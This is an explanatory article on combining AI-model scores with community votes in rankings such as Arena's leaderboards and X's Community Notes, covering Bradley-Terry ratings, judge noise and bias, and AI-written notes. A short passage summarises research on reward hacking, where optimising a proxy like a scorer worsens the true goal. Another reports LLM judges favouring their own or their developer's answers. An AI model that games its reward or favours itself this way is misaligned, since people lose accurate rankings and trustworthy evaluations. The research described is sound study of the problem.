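# Combining AI Scores with Community Votes: Consistency, Exploitation and Audit

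## What does it mean for an AI scorer and a community vote to be consistent?

A combined ranking orders contestants using scores from an AI model and votes from users of an open platform. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a public website that ranks AI models, publishes rankings of this kind. Community Notes also relies on users, who write notes that add context to posts on the social network X and rate notes written by others. A contestant is anyone who gains from a higher place, such as the developer of a model or the author of a note. The AI scorer is the model whose output counts as a judgement of quality. The scores and votes often disagree, and whether that is a fault depends on which kind of agreement one expected.

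In one such disagreement, an Arena user compared two answers about cake pans. One treated a 9-inch round pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, and the other pointed out the difference in volume. The user voted for the first answer, although at equal depth the rectangular pan holds nearly twice as much (its base measures 117 square inches, against about 64 for the round pan). Surge AI, which published the case, attributes the vote to the winning answer's confident look. Nobody knows what the voter was thinking, however, and Surge has an interest in making free votes look bad because it sells human evaluation of AI models.

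Arena now runs an AI scorer aimed at errors like this one. It extracts the checkable claims from each answer, search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and the answer with the higher average wins. In the cake pan example, it would very probably pick the answer that lost the vote. This can happen even when both signals are working, because they measure different things.

### What a vote records

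An Arena user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of the answers, a tie or "both are bad". The user learns which models wrote the answers only after voting. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe the decision with a simple model in which the voter perceives each answer as having some quality and has a threshold that an answer must reach. If neither answer reaches it, the vote is "both are bad"; otherwise the voter prefers the answer with the higher perceived quality. Because the paper's model uses perceived quality, a false claim that the voter doesn't notice doesn't lower an answer's quality, and looking thorough may raise the quality of a long answer.

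The four buttons therefore mix judgements of which answer is better with judgements of whether either is good enough, and the first kind is much steadier. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. People became harder to please over that period. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1% over the whole sample. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Rating one item on its own, as in Community Notes, is closer to the second kind of judgement, although the study did not cover that platform.

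The result of a community vote also depends on who votes. Anyone can use the site, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that the Arena data it analyses include no voter identities, so one person may have cast many votes. The result therefore reflects the preferences of a self-selected group of people, on prompts they wrote themselves.

### What an AI scorer records

The two main types of AI scorer are LLM judges and reward models. An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to grade an answer or choose the better of two. For instance, Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, showed each judge a request and two answers, asked which answer served the request better, and had it end with a verdict of A, B or tie. A reward model gives each answer a single number. Developers train it on recorded human preferences, adjusting it so that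 the answer people preferred scores above the one they rejected.

The choice between an LLM judge and a reward model is partly practical. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that an LLM judge needs no training and benefits from the abilities of the newest models, while a reward model can be more accurate and cheaper to run if it has enough data from the right domain. Arena reports that its own reward model for text predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than leading LLM judges. The distinction is also becoming less clear, as *RightDiff* (2026) lists a family of generative reward models, which write out a judgement in words before giving a preference.

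Consistency depends more on what the AI scorer is meant to measure. A reward model trained on votes estimates the vote, so it is wrong wherever it departs from what voters would say on average. A fact-checker is meant to measure factual accuracy, so it can disagree with voters and still be right, and if it always agreed with them it would add no information to the vote. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between its models' preference scores and their factuality scores, and gives this as the reason for adding the factuality signal.

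The same judge may also contradict itself depending on whether it marks each answer separately or compares two side by side. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found such contradictions in 23% of pairs with Llama-3.1-70B as judge. For example, the answer with the higher mark failed to win the comparison, or two answers with equal marks produced a winner. They attribute this mainly to the five-point scale, which gives answers of different quality the same mark. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points to a weakness in the comparison itself. GPT-4o-mini's marks for two sets of answers differed by 0.19 points on average on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant, but the model still named winners when made to choose, and its choices were often unstable.

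So it isn't obvious whether to trust pairwise preferences or absolute scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant features that LLM judges favoured, which reversed about 35% of the judges' pairwise preferences, compared with 9% for absolute scores. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies, but some instability remains. Han and Kim's five judges, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, changed their verdicts in 11% to 22% of battles when the two answers swapped places.

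### From single choices to a rating

Arena turns pairwise results into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every contestant one number, θ, and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two such numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Fitting the model means finding the numbers that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* counts a tie as half a win for each side and leaves out "both are bad" votes, which is one common way to handle the extra buttons. Most reward models use the same formula, applied to answers instead of contestants, so only differences between reward scores are meaningful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a reward of 3.2 by itself is not a probability.

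For display, Arena puts the ratings on the scale familiar from chess. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes a multiplication by 400 and an addition of 1,000, and calls the change purely cosmetic. The chess scale counts in powers of ten, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* notes, so a θ from the formula above, which uses powers of e, has to be divided by the natural logarithm of 10 (about 2.3) before the multiplication. With ratings R on this scale, the formula reads:

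P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A gap of 400 points means the stronger contestant has ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. With a gap of 100 points, it wins about 64% of comparisons, and with a gap of 10 points, about 51.4%. Neighbours near the top of a ranking can be that close, which their ranks alone don't show.

Rating each contestant with a single number also relies on a strong assumption, because no set of ratings can reproduce results in which A tends to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. Wang and colleagues found cycles and similar contradictions in about 15% of the groups of answers they gave Llama-3.1-70B to judge, so the ratings may hide some contradictions in the judgements they are based on.

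### Four senses of consistency

*Item agreement* means that the AI scorer and the voter make the same choice on a single item, such as one pair of answers. Measuring it requires doubly judged items, which have both an AI score and human votes. The raw match rate overstates how well the scorer tracks voters, because two coin flips would also match half the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's κ, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides the result by one minus the chance agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, a match rate of 75% gives a κ of 0.5.

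*Order agreement* means both signals rank the contestants in the same order. The usual measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of contestant pairs that both signals order the same way minus the share they order differently. Nine contestants form 36 pairs, so if the signals order two of those pairs differently, τ is 0.89.

Order agreement can hold where item agreement fails badly. Suppose contestants X and Y answer the same ten prompts:

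| Prompts | Voters prefer | AI scorer prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | X | Y |
| 5–6 | X | X |
| 7–10 | Y | X |

Suppose voters and the AI scorer each prefer X on six of ten prompts, but they agree on only two prompts. Both rankings put X first, even though the agreement is lower than chance would give. Rankings can also differ when agreement is high. If voters prefer X on 51 of 100 prompts and the scorer disagrees with them only on two of those 51, they agree on 98% of prompts, but the scorer prefers X on just 49 and the order flips.

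*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) argues that the effect of a scorer's errors on the ranking depends on how they are distributed among the contestants. Errors spread evenly tend to cancel in the total, whereas a modest number that all affect the same contestant can lower its rank. Real data show the pattern from the example in a milder form. On 4,000 Arena battles between nine models, one of Han and Kim's judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, had low agreement with the voters on individual battles (κ = 0.27), but its ranking was close to theirs (τ = 0.89). Other judges in the same study matched the voters' ranking much less closely, so a judge with low item agreement can't be assumed to rank well.

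*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that a large and varied field of systems inflates τ, because almost any scorer can tell a strong system from a weak one, while the practical question usually concerns a few strong systems. Arena publishes a rank spread for each model, which is the best and worst rank that its confidence interval allows. Where two models' spreads overlap, a reversal in their order between AI scores and votes may be due to chance.

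*Calibration* means that, over many items, a contestant does as well on average by the AI scores as by the votes. The table above passes this test, with 60% for X on both sides. A scorer can fail it and still rank contestants in the same order as the votes. Gera and colleagues found that for pairs in which voters favoured the stronger model about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B as judge tended to favour it more than 90% of the time. In rating points, a gap of about 240 becomes more than 380. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which model is better, but averaging the two signals gives extra weight to the one with larger gaps.

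The gap can also differ systematically from one contestant to the next. This is scorer bias, and more data will not remove it. In Han and Kim's study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite matched the voters' order as closely as Haiku did, but it scored Google's models about 15 percentage points higher than the voters had. A bias that large could easily have changed the order with a different set of rivals.

*Robustness* means that the agreement survives once contestants respond to the ranking. The other three senses describe existing answers, but a ranking gives developers and authors a reason to produce different ones. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this idea. It defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true goal under some base pattern of behaviour, and reward hacking as optimising the proxy with a worse result for the true goal than the base behaviour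 gave. In one of its traffic simulations, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Under ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When the researchers trained the cars' policy to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than before.

In a ranking, the base behaviour is whatever contestants did before they studied the scorer. A κ or τ from last year's answers describes only that period. Even a high correlation doesn't show where the scorer departs from the goal, because many proxies can have the same correlation with the goal and diverge from it in different cases. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) optimise against the worst proxy that the known correlation allows, instead of trusting the one at hand. The vote is also a proxy, and contestants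 can optimise for it too.

### Why platforms want both signals

Votes are slow to collect, and each one carries little information. If two models are 10 points apart, it takes about 4,600 decisive votes in direct comparison before the stronger model's expected lead exceeds the usual 95% margin of error. A 100-point gap takes about 50. Results against other opponents help, because the Bradley-Terry fit pools them, but a new model starts with none. Arena says its reward model can place a new model in under an hour instead of days. AI verdicts can also be cheap, as Han and Kim paid about $157 for more than 50,000 from five LLM judges.

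AI scorers can also check things that few voters have the time or knowledge to check. Used alone, however, a fact-checker rewards answers that say little, since making no claims is the surest way to avoid a false one. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* acknowledges that its checker is more pedantic than the average person, and compares a helpful, detailed answer that is 90% true with a nearly empty one that is entirely true. Most people would choose the detailed answer unless the stakes were extremely high, and including votes adds this preference to the ranking.

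## How do working ranking systems combine the two?

Ranking systems can use AI and community votes at different stages. Arena uses one AI scorer to vote on models that few people have judged yet, and another to check facts. On Community Notes, AI models write notes, and people rate them.

### AI votes for new models

AutoEval gives a new model a provisional rating before people have had time to vote on it. Arena launched it on 30 July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). The leaderboard labels these ratings "AutoEval" until enough human votes arrive to update them.

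The AI scorer behind AutoEval is a reward model that Arena trained on millions of votes. It has to be accurate about answers that voters will see next month, which Arena says is hard for several reasons. Voters' expectations change, and newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the differences that decide a vote get smaller. Training needs both old votes, which cover a wider range of cases, and recent ones, which reflect current taste. Ties are also ambiguous, because they can mean two good answers or two bad ones.

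To rate a new model, Arena follows four steps:

1. It samples prompts from real battles, each with an answer that another model gave.
2. It has the new model answer the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers, and a softmax function turns the difference into a probability. If the new answer scores 3.2 and the old one 2.5, the result is 1 / (1 + e^−0.7), or about 0.67. The new model gets 67% of a vote and its opponent gets 33%.
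4. Arena adds these fractional votes to the human votes on all the other models and fits the ratings in the usual way.

Nobody has to read the new model's answers, but its opponents' ratings still come from people, so the reward model's calibration is important. Suppose people would prefer the new model to a certain opponent 64% of the time, a lead of 100 points, but the reward model's votes average 72%. The new model is then rated 164 points ahead of that opponent. It may overtake other models that people prefer to it, even though the reward model correctly favored it over that opponent.

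The usual way of fitting the ratings already includes corrections for known biases in the human votes. In March 2026 Arena began converting 10% of its ordinary chats with a single model into battles, and since May the votes from these battles have counted. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its developer's models had also written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry model, which amounts to:

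P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂))

Here x₁ marks battles of this type, with A on the left, and x₂ marks which model, if either, comes from the same developer as the earlier turns. The fit estimates β₁ and β₂ together with the ratings, so a model doesn't gain points for appearing on the left.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate models released after that date. This is a sensible test because new models may write in ways that were absent from the reward model's training data. The rank correlation with the live ratings exceeded 0.98, and most AutoEval scores fell well within the live ratings' confidence intervals. The second result is more reassuring because it reflects calibration as well as rank order. However, the test covers at most three months, and developers had no public AutoEval score to optimise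 for during that time.

Arena also checked how often AutoEval picked the better model in head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models. It was right over 90% of the time when the live ratings differed by more than 10 points, and always right when they differed by more than 15. If the 90% figure includes the pairs more than 15 points apart, all the errors come from pairs 10 to 15 points apart, and accuracy for those pairs must be lower than the figure suggests. Arena says that even live votes can't separate models within 5 points of each other.

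Many of the gaps at the top of the leaderboard are smaller than this. On the Text Arena leaderboard that Arena (2026) published for 22 November, the first ten scores were 1,527, 1,520, 1,512, 1,512, 1,507, 1,504, 1,503, 1,502, 1,502 and 1,501. Of the 45 pairs these models form, 29 differ by 10 points or less, including 17 that differ by 5 or less, and only 11 differ by more than 15. Arena's test results suggest that AutoEval could distinguish the leader from the model in fifth place, but not from the one in second.

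Human votes don't settle the order at the top either. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports the margins of error for the same week as ±10 points for the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, from 4,262 votes, and ±5 points for Gemini 4 Argon in second place, from 27,193 votes. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is about ±11 points, which is larger than the 7-point lead. A few thousand votes are therefore not obviously better than AutoEval at ranking models with close scores.

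The margin of error on human votes, however, shrinks as votes accumulate, and is ±3 for Claude Opus 4.6, which has 84,188 votes. Arena could also generate as many AI votes as it liked, but only human votes can reveal scorer bias. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist promising models from a large pool before a full live evaluation. That use doesn't require AutoEval to distinguish between models of nearly equal quality.

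### Facts as a second criterion

Arena launched its factuality ranking for text and search on 14 July 2026. The ranking is off by default, and visitors who turn it on can't change the weight it gives to facts.

Arena starts with a random sample of battles and keeps only the claims in each answer that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. It would keep a claim about the US president's age, but not one about whether he is doing a good job or one about the details of an invented character. Arena then adjusts the probabilities from its search agents using a set of claims already known to be true or false, so that claims rated 80% likely should turn out true about 80% of the time.

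By July, Arena had labelled over 2 million claims from roughly 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. Text answers contained 5 claims on average and search answers nearly 10. About 87% of the claims in text and 89% of those in search were true.

Arena describes the rest of the calculation in words, and the formulas here are a reconstruction from that description. In a battle between answers A and B, let p̄_A and p̄_B be the average probabilities that their claims are true. The outcome y is the share of a factuality win that goes to A:

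y = 1 / (1 + e^−((p̄_A − p̄_B)/T))

The constant T determines how large a difference counts as a clear win. With T at 0.05, averages of 0.95 and 0.85 give A 88% of the win. Arena chose T so that these outcomes vary as much as human votes do. Since a human vote goes entirely to one side unless it is a tie, T must be small enough that many modest differences in accuracy become nearly complete wins. One false claim among five lowers an answer's average by up to 0.2, and at T = 0.05 a drop of 0.2 would give an error-free opponent 98% of the win.

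Arena then looks for a single set of ratings θ that fits both the votes and the factuality outcomes, by minimising a composite loss:

L(θ) = (1 − w) · L_votes(θ) + w · L_facts(θ) + λ‖θ‖²

Both L_votes and L_facts are the Bradley-Terry loss, which grows as the ratings predict the results less accurately. If P is the predicted chance that A wins, the loss on a factuality battle is −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]. The last term of the combined loss is a small penalty on extreme ratings. The weight w is 0.25 by default. L_votes and L_facts are presumably averages per battle, because the leaderboard has more than 9 million votes and far fewer audited battles. If the losses were totals, facts would carry less than 1% of the weight even with w at 0.25.

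Some answers make no checkable claims, and about 24% of text battles have none on either side. Arena has a rule for each case:

| Answers with checkable claims | Factuality outcome |
|---|---|
| Both | Share of the win set by the formula for y |
| One, and its claims are true in aggregate | Tie |
| One, and its claims are false in aggregate | Loss for the answer that made the claims |
| Neither | None, and the battle counts only as a vote |

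An answer without claims can therefore never lose on facts, even to a long and accurate one, so only the votes can penalise it.

A small example shows how the weight affects the order. Suppose contestant X would have a rating of 1510 on votes alone and 1450 on facts alone, while Y would have 1500 and 1490. If the combined rating is roughly the weighted average of the two, then:

X = 1510 − 60w

Y = 1500 − 10w

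X and Y are equal when w is 0.2. X leads at any lower weight and Y at any higher one, so Arena's 25% weight puts Y ahead by 2.5 points.

Without its small penalty, the composite loss for two contestants is lowest when X's predicted chance of winning equals the weighted average of its win rates, which are 51.4% on votes and 44.3% on facts. The lead then changes at a weight of 20.1% on facts. Averaging the ratings directly is a good linear approximation here because the gaps are small, but it could be further off with hundreds of contestants facing different opponents.

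At a weight of 25%, under the same approximation, a model loses its lead if it trails on facts by more than three times its lead on votes. The November leader was 7 points ahead on votes, so it would lose first place if the second-placed model were more than 21 points ahead on facts. The choice of weight can decide who comes first, and there is no statistical reason it must be 25%. Arena says the figure is meant to keep inaccurate models from scoring high while respecting the nuances of human preference.

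In July, most of the models ranked highest by votes lost points as the factuality weight rose. We would expect some of this even if popularity doesn't reduce accuracy, because when two rankings are only weakly correlated, the models at the very top of one will usually be lower in the other.

But results differed by developer. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models gained points or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models lost points or stayed level. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 dropped heavily. Newer models weren't always more accurate. The Gemini 2.5 series was still Google's most factual, and the Grok 4.1 models were much less factual than an earlier Grok 4. These results predate Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5, so they can't show how the November order would change.

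Arena also has a ranking of AI agents that draws on users' behaviour, such as signs of disapproval, rather than votes alone. Another of its signals measures how reliably an agent uses the command line. Arena used to detect failed commands with simple rules, but these flagged some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors. In October 2026 it replaced the rules with an LLM judge and also changed how it turned failures into a score. These changes shifted many models' results. Nobody votes on individual commands, so there are no votes to compare with the judge's decisions.

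### AI writers and human raters

In Community Notes, AI models may write notes, but only people's ratings determine which notes X shows. Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on Community Notes at X, argue for this division in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They argue that people trust notes because of who rates them, so AI writers can add speed and volume without undermining the system's legitimacy.

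The process begins with X users, whose posts and requests for notes determine which posts AI writers receive. A writer selects a post, looks for evidence and submits a note with a source. The note joins the same pool as notes by people, where raters mark it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X then applies bridging, which means ranking a note by approval from people who usually disagree. Its algorithm fits this formula to the ratings:

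r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The left side is the predicted rating of note n by user u, on a scale where "helpful" is 1 and "not helpful" is 0. The constant μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The factors f_u and f_n describe viewpoints, and their product is positive when the note appeals to the rater's side. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score.

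The fit penalises large intercepts, including i_n, more heavily than large factors, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible. X's documentation gives 0.40 as the standard threshold for publication and requires at least five ratings and some further checks.

For example, suppose 80 raters have f_u = 1 and 20 have f_u = −1, and that μ + i_u is 0.3 for all of them:

| | i_n | f_n | Rating from the 80 | Rating from the 20 | Average |
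|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Note B | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Note A has the higher average because of the larger group's ratings. X would publish only note B, whose score of 0.42 passes the threshold.

AI writing grew quickly under these rules. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes X displayed in the first three weeks of May. The largest AI writer is now the Community Writer, open-source software from X's team. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that it writes 52% of the notes that reach Helpful status.

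X has also tested combining AI and human work in the same note. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* describes a test in which a contributor's request for a note also starts an AI draft. Contributors can rate the draft or suggest improvements, and it can change in response.

People still make the final decision, but AI scorers influence which notes reach them. fg-zettelkasten's *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (2026), a summary of the paper by Miller and colleagues, describes the steps inside the Community Writer. One model predicts which posts deserve a note and lets through only 17.1% of posts in the largest feed. Two versions of Grok, SpaceXAI's language model, write the notes. Four filters reject weak drafts, and another model selects submitted notes for deletion. These steps are meant to save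 raters' time, which is the scarce resource in this design.

It seems to work. The Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes in June 2026 but used only 22% of the ratings, so its notes averaged about 40% as many ratings as other notes.

Ratings can also be used to train an AI note writer. Li and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts how raters with different viewpoints would rate a note. The system would use these predictions to calculate the note's expected helpfulness score, i_n, and use that score as the reward in training. They warn that a writer trained only to maximise this score would end up writing safe, bland notes, and suggest rewarding novelty as well. Miller and colleagues say community input guides the Community Writer in both training and operation.

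AI-written notes get better ratings than human-written ones. R Street found that 18.0% of AI notes became Helpful, more than double the human rate, and that among notes that reached a verdict, the success rates were 88.8% for AI and 68.5% for people. AI writers might not do better on the same posts, since every writer chooses what to write about. The gap held across topic categories such as politics and war, but categories that broad contain both easy and difficult posts.

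X's team also describes AI notes as an addition to human ones. According to fg-zettelkasten, the daily number of Helpful notes has risen by 86% since September 2025, and 42% of posts with a Helpful note had notes only from AI. But some of those posts might have received a human note if AI hadn't written one first. The Community Writer was first on 60% of posts, so it is uncertain how much AI notes really add.

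Most notes never get a verdict. R Street's two figures for AI notes imply that only about 20% did. Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, ran an AI writer before the US elections of November 2026. In her account, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, she wrote that about 87% of all notes were left unsettled. When influential accounts spread a false story that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution, writers proposed more than a hundred notes. Her bot's note received five ratings, and only about 2% of the notes were Helpful when she checked.

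The requirement for agreement across viewpoints explains part of this. It protects readers from one-sided notes, but it also holds back accurate notes where the sides dispute the facts. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, studied posts with false claims about the midterms and found that 93.1% carried no note. Adding AI writers can't solve this alone, because writing is no longer the bottleneck on such posts.

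X limits how many notes an AI account may submit according to how many of its notes succeed, which also gives writers a reason to avoid topics where notes rarely succeed. DiResta's bot began writing about health to increase its output, and its notes on harmless questions, such as the causes of body odour, did well.

### Human checks on a sample

X shows a Community Note only after enough people have rated it, so Community Notes can't grow faster than its supply of ratings. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed a design without this limit in *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (2025). Deep Funding uses this design to divide money among the open-source projects that Ethereum depends on. To divide the money fairly, it has to estimate how much each project contributed to the others, and there are far too many of these contributions for a jury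 to assess.

In Deep Funding, competing AI models propose values for all the links. Human jurors judge only a small sample, for instance by saying which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. The organisers score each model by how closely its values match the jurors' answers. The models that match best determine the final division of funding.

The jury in effect chooses between models, and its workload needn't grow with the number of projects. Entrants who don't know which links the jurors will examine have a reason to propose sensible values for every link. A bad value outside the sample can still go undetected. A project that no juror has looked at still receives whatever the best-fitting models proposed, whereas Community Notes keeps unrated items hidden.

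## Why do AI scorers and voters disagree?

Deep Funding rewards AI models for matching its jurors, which makes sense only if a mismatch is the model's mistake, and often it isn't. Some disagreement is noise, because people differ from one another and both people and models sometimes judge the same item differently a second time. Some is scorer bias, such as an LLM judge's preference for its own answers. The scores and votes may also measure different things, as a fact-check and a popularity vote do. With enough data, noise stops affecting the ranking, and a platform can measure scorer bias on items judged by both the AI and voters and then subtract it, but neither remedy works when the scores and votes measure different things.

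### Noise

If 70% of users prefer answer A to answer B, a perfect predictor of the vote will always pick A, and it will still match a single voter only 70% of the time. Two voters chosen at random match even less often, with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. For any share p of voters who prefer A:

agreement between two voters = p² + (1 − p)²

best possible match with one voter = the larger of p and 1 − p

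Measuring how often people agree with each other therefore gives a rough ceiling for any AI scorer.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often two people's verdicts on the same pair of answers conflict. Twenty graduate students compared answers to 50 questions from a set of 650, each with six answers. In the easy version, six models of very different strength wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. Two students judged each pair, seeing the answers in opposite orders. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones, counting a tie against a win as a conflict.

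Ignoring ties, those rates imply that a perfect scorer could match at most 67% to 79% of votes on the hard pairs and 86% to 92% on the easy ones. The upper figures apply if people disagree to the same degree on every pair. The lower ones apply if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. A judge that matches 70% of votes on hard pairs may therefore have little room to improve. Feng and colleagues also cite two well-known earlier studies in which human agreement was only 66% and 63%.

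The paper interprets its results as evidence that people struggle to keep their preferences consistent. But no student judged the same pair in both orders, so the test can't show that anyone contradicted themselves. Because the order changed along with the judge, the results could reflect stable differences in taste between students, a tendency among some of them to favour whichever answer came first, or both.

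The same goes for cycles. Each question had two verdicts on each of 15 pairs, and the study counted how many of these 30 verdicts would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. The average on hard questions was 6.5. About 5 of those changes were needed because each pair with conflicting verdicts requires at least one. The other 1.5 were needed because the remaining verdicts still didn't fit a single ranking. A group can produce such verdicts even when each member is consistent. Suppose three voters rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

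AI judges also add noise. In the same study, 13 models judged every pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent, giving conflicting verdicts on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones, while GPT-5-Chat did so on 14% and 44%. These rates measure how often a model disagrees with itself, so they aren't directly comparable to the students' rates, although the numbers are similar. Han and Kim tested newer judges on different pairs, so their results can't be used to tell whether models have become more consistent.

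Some of a model's noise is avoidable. When models wrote down their criteria once for each question and applied them to every pair of answers, conflicts on the hard questions fell by 16%. Feng and colleagues conclude that models otherwise shift their criteria depending on which pair they see. Panels of three models were slightly steadier than their steadiest member. Debates between several copies of one model made the verdicts less steady in three of four tests.

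Votes on an open platform are probably noisier than the students' verdicts. In a timing test for the same study, graduate-level researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes on an easy comparison and 10.4 minutes on a hard one. Few visitors to a free website would spend that long. Collecting more votes reduces the effect of this noise on the totals, but it can't raise the match rate on single items, because each new vote is just as unpredictable.

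### Scorer bias

Arena reported in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (30 September 2026) that LLM judges choose their own responses 70% more often than humans choose them. The increase is relative, so if people chose a model's answers in 40% of its battles, the model would choose them in 68% when acting as judge. On Arena's scale, the model would go from 70 points behind its typical opponent to 131 points ahead. The 70% figure is presumably an average, since a model that people choose more than 59% of the time cannot be chosen 70% more often.

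The comparison with people matters because a model may have a good reason to prefer its own answers. Self-preference often grows with a model's size and capability, so Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, ask whether it is harmful or reflects the better answers of stronger models. They point out that earlier studies relied mainly on subjective tasks, which have no answer key to show whether the judge was right. Human votes are a useful but imperfect benchmark, because a judge that spots an error most voters miss in a rival's answer will seem biased towards itself.

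Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, identify two mistakes in earlier measurements. Some studies counted real differences in quality as bias, and others assumed that models and people spread their marks in the same way. Spiliopoulou's team compared nine LLM judges with expert human ratings on more than 5,000 items. An invented example shows why both mistakes matter:

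| | Average mark for the judge's own answers | Average mark for other models' answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| The model as judge | 9.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

The judge scores its own answers 1.5 points above the rest, while people score them 1 point above. The extra half point may not be self-preference, because some judges use a wider range of marks than people do. If the judge also scores two other models 1.5 points apart when people score them 1 point apart, it is scoring its own answers the same way it scores other models' answers.

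Win rates can also suggest self-preference where there is none. In Gera and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-405B exaggerated the lead of stronger models. A judge like that would choose a strong model's answers more often than voters do, whether or not it wrote them. Approving its own wrong answer isn't proof of self-preference either, because a model that gets a question wrong may well be unable to identify the right answer. A fair test compares how often it approves its own wrong answers with how often it approves another model's wrong answers to the same questions.

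A judge may also favour other models from its own developer, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did with Google's models in Han and Kim's study, so stopping models from judging their own answers isn't enough to remove the bias. A panel of judges from five developers would reduce the effect of each judge's favouritism to about a fifth, but models from a developer with no judge on the panel would get no such boost.

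AI judges' choices also depend on how an answer is presented. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), when researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases. The average reversal rate across five presentation features was 28.6%. In separate tests, changes in length reversed 36.6% of judgements. GPT-4o is an old model, so current judges may be less sensitive to these changes.

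Whether an AI scorer's preference for lists counts as bias depends on the voters. If they like lists just as much, the AI scores will match the votes, and comparing the two won't reveal a problem. The voter who chose the confident answer about cake pans may have had a similar bias. Agreement between scores and votes is reassuring only to the extent that their errors are independent.

Arena claims that its reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than leading LLM judges, which gives some idea of how much disagreement is systematic. If a judge matched 65% of votes, the reward model would match 70–75%, depending on whether the figure is a relative increase or percentage points. Since no scorer can predict a voter's random choices, the improvement must come from tastes that the reward model learned from votes and the other judges lack, or from less noise in its own scores. Those tastes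 include any that voters would rather not have. If people tend to reward a confident tone, a model trained on their votes will learn to reward it too.

A platform with enough votes can measure and correct scorer bias. It can estimate how far the AI scores differ from the votes for each developer's models, or for long answers, and subtract that difference from the scores. This makes sense for a scorer meant to predict votes, but not for a fact-checker.

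### Different targets

Voters on Arena also compare AI systems that search the web and cite what they find. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 24,000 of these conversations, with about 12,000 votes, and reports that voters favoured answers with more citations, even when the cited content didn't directly support the claims. This is a correlation, and answers with many citations may also be more thorough in other ways. But an AI scorer that opened every link would mark unsupported citations down, and collecting more votes wouldn't remove its disagreement with the voters.

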